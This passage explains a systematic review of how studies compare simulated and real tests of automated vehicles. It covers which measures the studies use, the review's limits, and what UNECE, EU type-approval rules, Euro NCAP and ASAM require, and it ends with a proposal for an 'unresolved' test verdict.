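Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and 103 of those do not also set out to measure it. Nearly all 235 report some evaluation, and 132 compare simulated results directly with real ones. This comparison is most needed in the studies that only try to reduce the gap, but 44% of them make it, compared with 71% of those that both measure and reduce it. Fifteen of the studies that only try to reduce the gap have no substantive evaluation.

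What researchers compare is mostly an early link in the chain from image to accident:

| Kind of measure | Studies out of 235 |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as detection accuracy or image similarity | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| No measure reported | 23 |

Of the 61 studies that use more than one of the first four kinds, nine use at least three and three use all four. Only eight report pass or fail rates or how often a human had to take over, the measures closest to a test verdict. Even a study that covers all four kinds may not have checked whether a difference in the images changed the driving and whether that change altered the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not record which studies checked this, so the number is unknown.

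The review excludes industrial reports and anything without verifiable peer review, so companies may have much better evidence than the published literature suggests. The three reviewers also divided most of the screening and did not check each other's selections in the main phase. Still, 80% of the studies released no code or data, so outsiders can't compute the missing comparisons.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report the full table of passes and failures in both settings, separately for routine scenes and those near the limit of acceptance. An engineer could use these tables to calculate the miss rate, false alarm rate and correlation needed for the formulas above.

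### What regulators and test bodies ask for

Regulators generally use a credibility assessment to decide whether a manufacturer's virtual tests count as evidence. This means checking whether the simulation is good enough for the manufacturer's intended use.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules, has issued guidelines on a "new assessment/test method" (NATM) for automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers that rely on virtual tests to show that their simulation tools are credible.

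The recommendation on extrapolation covers scenes that have no real counterpart, but leaves the justification to the manufacturer. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that researchers still have to translate such aims into measurable criteria, with limits on the discrepancy acceptable for a given claim. It also matters what the manufacturer compares. If a simulated and a physical car follow the same path after both have detected an obstacle, that confirms the model of the brakes and tyres but gives no evidence about the images.

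Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards safety ratings to new cars, has a virtual testing protocol that combines qualification of the simulation model with physical tests to verify the results. The protocol allows idealised perception, meaning the simulated car can receive correct information about its surroundings instead of extracting it from images. This is reasonable for judging how a car brakes and steers once it has recognised a hazard. But such a test may never use the car's vision network, so it could miss the network's failure to detect pedestrians in the rain. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore say the qualification supports a bounded assessment but does not establish that perception is robust.

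ASAM, an industry body that standardises formats for vehicle testing, has a project on how companies should exchange information about simulation quality but has not yet released a standard. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest a third verdict besides pass and fail. If a plausible difference between simulation and reality could change the result, the assessor would leave the verdict unresolved, and the developer would settle it with physical tests. In the braking scene, the verdict would be unresolved for a network that finds the near car with a confidence of 0.52 against a threshold of 0.50. A network with a confidence of 0.95 would pass, provided that matched pairs in similar rain had shown differences much smaller than its 0.45 margin above the threshold.
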